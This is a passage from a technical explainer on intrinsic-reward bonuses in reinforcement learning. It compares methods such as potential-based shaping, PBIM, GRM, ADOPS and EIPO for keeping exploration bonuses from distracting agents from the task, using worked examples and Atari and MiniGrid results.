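Designers can also multiply the two rewards. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, trained a simulated six-legged robot to walk with a reward of the form

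r_task^ξ × r_intrinsic^(1−ξ)

The intrinsic reward in the walking experiment was high when the robot's sensor readings were varied but predictable, so it wasn't a surprise bonus. Of the five values of ξ tested, 0.75 produced the fastest walking. With the task reward alone (ξ = 1), more than half of the 30 runs made no significant progress. Multiplying the rewards this way would give the agent nothing for watching the television, because the task reward is zero while it watches. But the agent would also get nothing for any other move before the exit, so this method can't help it find a reward it has never seen.

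### One weight, sixty games

Researchers have usually tuned bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tried the same settings on a few other hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the benefits carry over to the rest of the Atari games. They added each bonus to Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. They compared the results with those of Rainbow with occasional random moves and no bonus. In the table, CTS and PixelCNN are the statistical models used in two versions of the pseudo-count bonus.

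| Average score | No bonus | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 |
| Up'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 21,800 | 24,751 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 2,171 | 32 |

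All four bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge. Gravitar and Private Eye are also considered hard to explore, but all four bonuses hurt in Gravitar and none clearly helped in Private Eye. Across all 60 games, RND's average score was higher than the comparison agent's in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one, though many of the differences were tiny. Outside Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses' gains weren't concentrated in games that are hard to explore.

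In the racing game Enduro, the surprise bonus seems to have displaced a task the ICM agent had already learned. The agent averaged 1,727 points after 10 million frames and 1,683 after 50 million, then 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The agent without a bonus stayed above 2,100 from 50 million frames on. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* also singles out Enduro as a game where ICM's bonus conflicts badly with the score.

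To test whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the weights too large for easier games, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the CTS bonus on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. Scores rose on some of those five, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside the set. This doesn't quite rule out overly large weights, because the best β for each bonus was the smallest value they tried. Training for a billion frames didn't help the bonuses on the hard games either, except that RND improved further in Montezuma's Revenge.

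Rainbow may also have needed less help from a bonus than earlier agents. It replays its most informative experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus to draw it back to the same place. But *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* found a similar pattern with PPO, which has no such replay. With one fixed bonus weight across 61 Atari games, a run with RND had a 49% chance of beating a run without it. RND raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.2 to 2,280 and lowered it in James Bond from 13,416 to 3,972. Normalizing the task reward as well as the bonus brought the James Bond score back to 13,474, which suggests that mismatched scales had caused the loss.

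Malegaonkar and colleagues asked a related question in 2026 by keeping the game fixed and changing its task reward. In the invisible-path game, one version paid only for success, and another also paid 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. They used two bonuses with a normalized weight of 0.03. E3B pays on every move for observations unlike those earlier in the episode, while NovelD pays only on the first visit in an episode, and only if the new place is sufficiently more novel than the last. These are the success rates over ten runs for three of the memory networks:

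| Task reward | Memory network | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | GRU | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Success only | RetNet | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Success only | GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| Progress as well | GRU | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| Progress as well | RetNet | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Progress as well | GatedDeltaNet | 67% | 65% | 82% |

The E3B bonus more than tripled RetNet's success rate under one task reward but lowered it by 14 points under the other. Malegaonkar and colleagues think E3B interferes when the task reward is already guiding the agent, because it adds its own signal on every move. NovelD adds its bonus less often and did less harm. Neither bonus made much difference in a different task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence it had just seen and had nothing to explore.

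They also tried a larger E3B weight on the version that rewarded only success. After 5 million steps, two of the memory networks averaged success rates of about 22% and 23% at a weight of 0.03, but both scored zero at 0.1. They ran each network only once at the higher weight, but none of the weights they had tested between 0.003 and 0.03 had caused such a collapse.

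## Can the bonus be reshaped so that the best policy stays the same?

The safe weight for a surprise bonus depends on facts about the task that a designer usually doesn't know. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. Ordinary surprise bonuses don't have this form. Since 2024, a group led by Grant Forbes at North Carolina State University has devised several ways to convert them to it, and tested these on small grids and on Montezuma's Revenge.

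### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four squares in a row with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever then earns more reward than one that reaches the goal.

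The remedy is to charge 3 for every step back. The pair of steps then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell's general version assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the row of squares, Φ rises by 3 from each square to the next and γ is 1. The theorem is that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potentials.

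The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). Each later potential cancels in the same way, like the sections of a folding telescope, so after T moves only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out when the term for the last state disappears. If the task goes on forever, discounting shrinks it to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, it is enough for the designer to set the potential of every final state to 0. What remains is −Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change where it started. The same sum works from any state, so for every action a

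Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

In the four-move maze, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the exit, with γ = 0.9. The four moves of the direct route earn extra rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to 4 after discounting. An agent that takes one step, goes back to the start and then walks out earns 1.3, then −0.6, then the same four rewards two moves later. These also add up to 4 after discounting. The detour still lowers the task return from 0.729 to 0.59, so the direct route remains best.

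Klassen points out that the subtraction applies to every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the maximum on the combined reward therefore also falls 0.1 short on the task. Potential-based shaping thus preserves near-optimal policies as well, which matters to a designer who needs a minimum level of performance.

If a time limit can end the episode in any state, the agent influences which state comes last, and the leftover term rewards it for ending in a state with high potential. Marek Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

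The 1999 paper also proves that any reward change other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, though not necessarily in a particular one. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for each library book isn't potential-based, but it wouldn't have kept the agent from the exit next door. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, a 2022 paper, characterizes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer has to know something about the task to use the additional changes in this set.

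Choosing a useful potential also takes knowledge. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, because the reward and bonus then add up to 0 on average for every optimal move and to less for any other, so the agent need only look one move ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell instead estimated the values using the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and agents learned much faster.

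Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose bonus comes from a fixed potential makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with those potentials in its table of values. A fixed potential therefore amounts to an initial guess about which states are good, whereas surprise bonuses are meant for tasks where nobody has a good guess.

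### Why a surprise bonus doesn't fit

F depends only on the state the agent leaves and the one it enters, whereas a surprise bonus depends on the agent's whole history. A count bonus for the same move shrinks with every visit, and an RND bonus depends on everything the predictor network has trained on.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change during training without changing the best policy, if the reward for each move uses the old potential of the state the agent leaves and the new potential of the state it enters. The potentials still cancel when these rewards are added up. But a surprise bonus rewards the agent for reaching an interesting state without subtracting a matching amount when it leaves, so the bonuses don't cancel.

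With γ = 0.99, a potential-based reward can give β for every move spent watching the noisy television only if the potential in front of it is −100β. Walking away to a square with a potential of 0 then gives 100β at once, which equals the discounted total from watching forever. A surprise bonus gives nothing for walking away, so watching the television can give more total reward than reaching the exit.

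### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, noticed that any bonus already nearly has the right form. Let U be the discounted sum of all bonuses from the current move to the end of the episode. The bonus for the current move is then U now minus γ times U one move later, which is a difference of potentials with Φ = −U. Nobody needs to know U in advance, because the agent receives only the difference. But the cancellation leaves the total bonus for the episode, which the agent's actions affect.

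Their method, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (PBIM), pays the bonus normally until the last move and then takes it all back. Each bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every move since the agent received it, because a later charge counts for less. If an episode has N moves and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the final charge is

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ

Suppose an agent receives bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on its first three moves, and the episode ends on the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the penalty on the fourth move is 0.5/0.729 + 0.3/0.81 + 0.2/0.9 ≈ 1.28. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is 0.93, which equals the discounted sum of the three bonuses.

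After the first move, the agent still faces a deduction for an earlier bonus of 0.5, and nothing it does can change that. Any further bonus will bring a matching deduction, so the agent gains nothing by seeking one. The earlier deduction is the same for every action, so only the task reward can make one action better than another.

The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. RND and ICM meet the second condition, but a bonus for "empowerment", which measures how much influence the agent will have over its future, generally doesn't.

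A perfect planner would anticipate the deduction at the end, so the bonus would give it no reason to explore. PBIM can help only an agent that is still learning. Such an agent quickly connects its moves with the bonuses that follow, but takes much longer to connect them with the deduction. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe this delay as an advantage. The bonus can guide the agent early on, and the agent should learn to ignore it later if it conflicts with the task.

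Because of the delay, reaching the goal can trigger the deduction by ending the episode, so the agent may first learn to avoid the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The adjusted bonuses before the last move then average about zero, and so does the deduction.

Long episodes cause a more serious problem. With γ = 0.99, the deduction for a bonus from 4,500 moves earlier is about 4 × 10¹⁹ times the bonus. Discounted back to the move that earned the bonus, the deduction is worth no more than the bonus, so the theorem still holds. But the neural network has to learn from both ordinary-sized rewards and deductions this large.

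### Repaying sooner

The 2024 work by Forbes and colleagues also introduced *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), which lets the designer decide when the agent repays each bonus. The agent must repay every bonus exactly once, with the same adjustment for discounting, and never before receiving it. In the version they tested, repayment comes D moves later or at the end of the episode, whichever is sooner:

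F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ

This is the reward for a move in the middle of an episode. A very long delay reproduces PBIM, while a delay of 0 cancels each bonus at once and leaves the agent with the task reward alone. For the four-move example, the payments are:

| Move | Ordinary bonus | PBIM | GRM with a delay of one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
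| 4 | 0 | −1.28 | −0.22 |
| Discounted total | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

With a delay of one move, the agent gains mainly when it moves somewhere more surprising than where it has just been. If a television gives the agent a bonus of β on every move and γ is 0.99, the agent gets β for the first look and then loses about 1% of β on each later one, so it has no lasting reason to watch. But the agent can quickly learn that the bonuses cancel out, and then they stop guiding it.

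Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written as some form of GRM. They tested both methods in an 8 × 8 MiniGrid world, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 moves. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current position during the episode.

Such a bonus can make loitering worthwhile. Standing still for one move on a new square earns a bonus of α/2, and the delay reduces the discounted return by at most 1 − γ times the reward for reaching the goal. In the first setting below, the bonus is 0.0025 and the loss is about 0.01, so loitering isn't worthwhile. In the other two, it is, because the bonuses are 0.01 and 0.0125 and the loss is at most 0.005. The table gives the average number of moves per episode at the end of training.

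| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 35.9 | failed | failed |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | failed | failed |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalized | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 36.2 | failed | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalized | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

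As the arithmetic predicts, the ordinary bonus made little difference in the first setting and added more than 20 moves in the others. GRM with a delay of 10 removed nearly all of this distraction. The agent trained with GRM also learned the task where the agent with only the task reward failed, so in this case the bonus was both useful and subordinate to the task.

The agent trained with normalized PBIM still took over 50 moves after 10 million training steps, although the best policy was to take the direct route. The deduction at the end of the episode apparently came too late for the agent to fully learn to ignore the bonus. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

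Forbes and colleagues also tested a cliff-edge grid that Q-learning can solve without a bonus. An agent trained on the task reward alone found the best route, 13 moves long, in about 500 episodes. With an ordinary RND bonus, the agent needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and it settled on a worse route. With GRM and a delay of one move, the agent reached the best route in all ten runs. No agent with a corrected bonus learned faster than the agent trained on the task reward alone.

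The MiniGrid study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues showed that GRM doesn't always restore the behavior an agent would have without a bonus.

### Letting the bonus fade

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) was developed to fix a faulty method of following advice. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any adviser's rewards into a potential that the agent learns during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) found an error in their proof. The agent has to add the current potential back when it chooses an action, even if the potential started at zero.

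The error mattered even on a grid of four squares, where agents using the original method never settled on the best route when the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the corrected method did find that route, as guaranteed, but they learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good.

PIES keeps the task values and the advice in separate tables. The agent takes the action with the highest

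Q(s, a) + ξ × A(s, a)

where A is the estimated value of following the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0. From then on, the agent chooses by task value alone, so the advice can't change which policy is best.

PIES learned the best route on the small grid even with the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than an agent without advice. But the experimenters chose the fading time to suit the advice, with 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the fixed schedule because it can keep bad advice for too long and drop good advice too soon. A surprise bonus has the same problem, since a designer rarely knows how long the agent will need to explore.

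### Correcting only what conflicts with the task

PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus in the long run, and PIES eventually stops giving it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three remove more of the bonus than necessary. For example, a bonus that duplicates the task reward can't change the best policy, but GRM would cancel it anyway.

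Their own method, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), corrects the bonus only where it would make a bad action for the task look good, or a good one look bad. It uses two critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. One critic covers the task (E, for extrinsic) and the other covers the bonus (I, for intrinsic). V_E and V_I are the values of the current state if the agent follows its current policy, and Q_E is the task value of taking a particular action first. If that action earns a bonus F and leads to state s′, the method calculates

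gap = V_E + V_I − [Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)]

The gap is the combined value of the state minus the combined value of the action. ADOPS then adds one of two corrections to the bonus:

- If Q_E < V_E, the correction is min(0, gap − ε).
- If Q_E ≥ V_E, the correction is max(0, gap).

If an action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behavior, the correction lowers the bonus just enough to make the action worse overall by a tiny margin ε. If the action is at least as good for the task as the usual behavior, the correction raises the bonus when the action would otherwise look worse overall.

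For example, an agent can walk to an exit, watch a television or look at a wall. It currently chooses the exit two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. V_E is 0.8 and V_I is 0.3, so the state's combined value is 1.1.

| Action | Task value | Bonus now | Discounted later bonuses | Combined value | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
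| Television | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 − ε |
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Without corrections, the television looks best by a wide margin. With them, the exit is worth 1.1 and the television just under 1.1. The method doesn't correct the wall's bonus because it was too small to make the wall attractive. Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

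### What the ADOPS proof assumes

ADOPS compares an action with the agent's average behavior, not with the best action available. Suppose the agent above also has a scenic route to the exit, with a task value of 0.85 and a very large bonus. Because 0.85 is above the current average of 0.8, ADOPS doesn't reduce the bonus, and the agent may learn to take the scenic route every time.

V_E is then 0.85. The direct exit is better for the task, at 0.9, so ADOPS raises the exit's combined value until it at least matches the scenic route's. But if the two values are only tied, the agent has no reason to switch to the direct exit.

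To rule out this outcome, Forbes and colleagues assume that a learner ends up only with *stable* policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would produce a new policy that is at least as good when judged under the old policy and strictly better when judged under the new one. Always taking the scenic route is unstable because if the agent takes the direct exit even occasionally, V_E rises above 0.85, the scenic route falls below average, and ADOPS cuts the route's bonus.

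Forbes and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because any competent learner should try small variations on what it already does. That seems right for a small table of values and a learner that keeps experimenting. A neural network is less predictable, since changing its behavior on one screen also changes it on others. The margin could also be very small. Forbes and colleagues set ε at 0.0000001, so in the worst case an error of one part in a million by the critic would be enough to rank the television above the exit.

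The critics cause a more basic difficulty early in training. V_E and Q_E measure what the agent would earn under its current policy. If a locked room contains a large reward that the agent has never reached, the task critic has no data showing that the path there is valuable. If that path looks slightly worse than the agent's usual behavior, ADOPS will cut the bonus for exploring it. Even if the critics' values are exactly right for the current policy, this cut could discourage the agent from finding a better one.

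If the agent has never found task reward, accurate critics would give every action a task value of 0, so all actions would fall under the second case. ADOPS would raise those with a below-average combined value to the average and leave the more surprising ones unchanged, so the bonus would still favor surprising actions, but by less. Once the agent always took the most surprising action, ADOPS would raise the others to tie with it. In practice the critics' estimates are noisy, so the tie wouldn't be exact.

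A variant called ADOPES avoids much of this by multiplying the correction by a number that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the ordinary bonus and ends with the full ADOPS reward. Forbes and colleagues introduced it because critics become more accurate with training. Delaying the correction also gives the agent time to find rewards before the task value of its actions starts to affect the bonus.

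### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge. Every agent learned with PPO and received an RND bonus, either unchanged or converted by one of the methods. Twenty agents received the unchanged bonus. The p-values below give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

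| Method | Runs | Final task score compared with the ordinary RND bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 | never scored |
| PBIM, normalized | 1 | never scored |
| GRM | 10 | lower (p = 0.031) |
| GRM, normalized | 10 | lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | 20 | lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher (no p-value given) |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | higher (no p-value given) |

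PBIM failed because its penalty grew enormously. Episodes could last 4,500 moves, and Forbes and colleagues saw penalties of roughly the calculated size. The agents almost immediately learned to stand still, and then never explored or scored. The researchers ran each version only once, which would normally be too few runs to support a conclusion, but here they could trace the failure to its cause.

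For GRM, they first tried a range of delays with one run each. Shorter delays worked better, so the main comparison used a delay of one move, which keeps the deductions small. The agents still scored lower than those with the ordinary bonus. The version without normalization seemed to do better than the normalized one, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

PIES did well at first. Its bonus faded steadily and reached zero halfway through training. As that point approached, the agents' scores fell rapidly and never recovered. Once the bonus was gone, the agents trained only on the task reward, so the guarantee about optimal policies held trivially, but they evidently still needed the bonus. Forbes and colleagues tested only one fading schedule, so a slower one might have done better.

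The early success of PIES suggests that the ordinary bonus was too large. All methods started from the weight of 1 used in the original RND experiments, and during the first half of training PIES was RND with a shrinking weight. ADOPES with half the bonus also learned faster than the other runs, which supports the same explanation.

All three ADOPS variants beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. Their advantage over the ordinary bonus is less certain. The paper gives a p-value for that comparison only for ADOPES, the best of the three. That p-value is 0.038, which would not be significant after the usual adjustment for testing three variants. A cautious reading is that ADOPS keeps the benefit of the bonus on this game, while the older corrections lose much of it.

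The experiment doesn't show why ADOPES did better. It may have helped by removing bonuses that conflicted with the task. But this also lowers the total bonus, and the evidence from PIES suggests that smaller bonuses help anyway. An ordinary RND agent with half the bonus would have helped separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also has no agent trained on the task reward alone, so it can't show directly whether any of the bonuses reduced task performance.

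Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS only on Montezuma's Revenge. That game is good for testing whether a correction destroys useful exploration, but less suitable for testing whether it protects the task, because the ordinary RND bonus helps so much there. In Enduro, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw an agent with an ICM bonus lose a skill it had already learned, so that game would be a harder test of protection.

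## Can task performance be made a constraint?

ADOPS and the other corrections change the bonus so that it can't make a bad policy look good. A designer can instead leave the bonus alone and let the agent seek surprise only among policies that do the task well enough.

### Surprise as a tiebreaker

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* introduced *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO) in 2022. It starts from the strictest version of this idea. Let J_task(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and J_surprise(π) its expected total bonus. The problem is to

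maximize J_task(π) + J_surprise(π), subject to J_task(π) = J*

where J* is the best task return that any policy can achieve. All policies that meet the constraint have the same task return, so only surprise distinguishes them. If a maze has two equally short routes, the agent takes the more surprising one, but it never takes a longer route.

With the television ten squares from the exit, a bonus above 0.009 per move kept the agent watching forever. Under the constraint, the agent has to earn the full 0.904, so it must leave at once, however large the bonus.

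We know the figure of 0.904 only because the example is simple. In most tasks nobody knows the best achievable return, and the reason to train an agent is to find a policy that achieves it.

### A floor that rises with the agent

EIPO replaces the unknown J* with the return of a second policy, in four steps.

1. **Train two policies.** The *mixed policy* learns from the task reward and the bonus. The *task policy* learns from the task reward alone, and its current return stands in for J*.
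2. **Put a price on falling short.** A number α ≥ 0, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, sets the price. The mixed policy maximizes J_task(mixed) + J_surprise(mixed) + α[J_task(mixed) − J_task(task)]. It can't affect the last term, so in practice it trains on the reward (1 + α)r_task + r_surprise.
3. **Adjust the price.** The update is α ← α − 0.005 × [J_task(mixed) − J_task(task)]. If the mixed policy earns 0.4 and the task policy 0.9, α rises by 0.0025. If the mixed policy is ahead, α falls and the bonus counts for more.
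4. **Take turns.** One policy collects experience while the algorithm mainly improves the other, and they swap when the objective stops improving. Swapping after every round of training worked worse.

Before either policy has found the exit, both have a task return of zero, so the constraint doesn't limit the mixed policy's exploration. If the mixed policy finds the exit, the task policy also learns from that experience, which raises the minimum return the constraint requires.

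*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) also uses a Lagrange multiplier with a target that changes as the agent learns, and it restricts what counts as novel. A simulated humanoid's state consists of 376 numbers, but the bonus depends on only two that matter for the task. Such a bonus would ignore the library beside the exit, but only if the designer knew that books were irrelevant.

EIPO's practical algorithm departs from the exact problem in several ways. It reuses one policy's experience to train the other, which works only if the two behave similarly. Its derivation also assumes the two are identical whenever the mixed policy's turn begins, but nothing in the algorithm ensures this.

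The multiplier α can also change too slowly. For an agent beside the television with β = 0.1, watching forever is worth 10, so α must exceed about 10.1 before walking to the exit is worth more. EIPO starts α at 0.5, and each update adds at most 0.0045 even if the task policy already walks straight out, so α needs over 2,100 updates to reach 10.1. Most of EIPO's Atari runs had 3,000 rounds of training, and α could change at most every other round, which allows at most 1,500 updates.

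### Sixty-one Atari games

The EIPO experiments used the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five agents per method on each game, mostly trained for 49 million frames. A run with ordinary RND had a 49% chance of beating a run trained on the task reward alone, while an EIPO run had a 65% chance (95% confidence interval 62–67%). EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. These percentages count any win, however small.

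These are average scores from seven of the games. Decoupled RND uses separate exploration and task policies. The last three methods also normalize the task reward.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | Fading RND | Decoupled RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 12,322 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
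| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 32,326 | 42,300 | 50,798 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 20,078 | 11,292 | 12,472 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 140,334 | 138,957 | 137,036 |
| Boxing | 79.5 | 79.9 | 60.3 | 1.9 | 79.5 |

EIPO kept RND's gain in Montezuma's Revenge and avoided its loss in James Bond. In six games, the researchers also tried a fixed weight chosen separately for each game. It didn't match EIPO, which suggests that changing the weight during training helps. α rose over time in most games but fell in some. In Carnival, a late fall coincided with a jump in the score.

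However, in a dozen games EIPO scored lower on average than the agent trained on the task reward alone. Many of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but in Asterix and Crazy Climber they were 13% and 9%. This can happen even if the constraint holds perfectly, because EIPO compares the mixed policy with a task policy that shares its experience and part of its network, and that task policy may be worse than one trained independently.

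The method was less reliable with ICM's bonus, which the researchers tried on six games without retuning EIPO. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colors when the agent dies, so ICM rewards dying. EIPO reduced the resulting drop in performance. In Enduro, EIPO still did poorly because it couldn't turn the bonus off completely. The bonus's relative weight is 1/(1 + α), which approaches zero only as α grows without limit.

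### A weak reference makes a weak constraint

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks. Hong and Agrawal had also worked on EIPO. The extra reward came from hand-written hints, such as a reward for staying upright, rather than a surprise bonus. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but no better than training on the hints alone. The task policy was often so poor that having to match its performance was a weak constraint.

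*Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization* (HEPO) uses a policy trained only on the extra reward as its reference. The HEPO policy and the reference policy both collect experience in every round, which worked better than having them take turns. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the policy trained on hints. It also scored higher than EIPO in Montezuma's Revenge, with RND's bonus as the extra reward.

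With a surprise bonus, though, HEPO's floor is the task return of an agent that seeks only surprise. That may be a useful standard in Montezuma's Revenge, where exploring leads to points. But if there is a noisy television, such an agent keeps watching it and earns nothing from the task, so the floor is zero. HEPO may therefore learn faster than EIPO on some tasks but protect the task less when it conflicts with the bonus.

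The EIPO researchers hoped their method would become the standard way to explore, but *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the weight on the bonus as typically fixed and tuned by hand.

Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO is not guaranteed to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. They are right, but the missing guarantee is harmless in the exact constrained problem, because a longer route never becomes optimal. If two routes are equally short, only the more surprising one remains optimal, whereas policy invariance would keep both.

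The objection matters more for the practical algorithm. Suppose the task policy has stopped improving at 100 points in a game where 1,000 are possible. A mixed policy that scores 100 and then spends its time seeking surprises meets the constraint. ADOPS has a proof, but it assumes accurate critics and a learner that settles only on stable policies. Its main experiments didn't include EIPO, so they can't show which method protects task performance better in practice.

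### Strict ranking and slack

*Lexicographic* methods rank objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. EIPO's exact problem is lexicographic, with the task first and surprise second. An "ideal" version of ADOPS, which Forbes and colleagues consider usually infeasible, relies on the same ranking because it uses the largest bonus available to a policy that is already optimal for the task.

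A simple lexicographic agent keeps separate estimates of task value and surprise value. In each state, it considers only the actions with the highest estimated task value and picks the most surprising of them. Until it finds a task reward, every action has an estimated task value of zero, so it chooses by surprise alone. After it finds a reward of 0.1, it ranks the path to that reward above all others, even if an unexplored room contains a reward of 1.

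Learned estimates are also almost never exactly equal. If two routes are both worth 0.729 but the agent estimates them at 0.731 and 0.727, surprise has no influence on the choice. Practical methods therefore need *slack*, a margin within which the agent treats task values as equal.

Small losses allowed at each step can add up. At the television, leaving now is worth 0.904, and watching for one more move before leaving is worth 0.895. If the agent may take any action within a margin of 0.01 of the best, it can watch for one more move. It faces the same choice on the next move, so it can watch forever and lose the whole task reward without ever exceeding that margin.

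A designer can avoid this by applying the slack to the whole policy. With a floor of 0.894, the agent may watch once but not twice. But J_task is an average, so the floor also allows a policy that leaves immediately in 99 of 100 episodes and never leaves in the other. That policy's expected task return is 0.895, the same as watching once every time. A designer who can't tolerate an occasional complete failure needs to constrain individual episodes.

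### One policy to explore and one to do the task

The two objectives can also be given to separate policies. An exploration policy seeks surprise, and a task policy learns from the recorded experience using only the task reward. The size of the surprise bonus therefore doesn't affect the task policy's reward, and the designer deploys only the task policy.

The bonus still determines what data the task policy learns from. If the exploration policy spends all of training in front of a television, the recorded data never includes the exit. The task policy then can't learn the way out, even though it was never rewarded for watching the television.

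Even a recording that contains the exit may not be enough, because PPO limits how much a policy can learn from another policy's experience. In EIPO's version, the data stop making a good action more likely once the policy being trained chooses it more than 1.1 times as often as the policy that collected the data. If the exploration policy takes the exit 10% of the time, this experience can raise the task policy's probability of taking it to only 11% in one round.

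Decoupled RND, which the EIPO researchers adapted from a 2021 method, deals with this by penalizing the exploration policy for behaving differently from the task policy. Measured against task-only training, it did no better overall than RND with a normalized task reward. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because the penalty tied the exploration policy to a task policy that had learned nothing. In Boxing it scored 1.9, while task-only agents averaged 79.5, so keeping the rewards separate doesn't guarantee good task performance.

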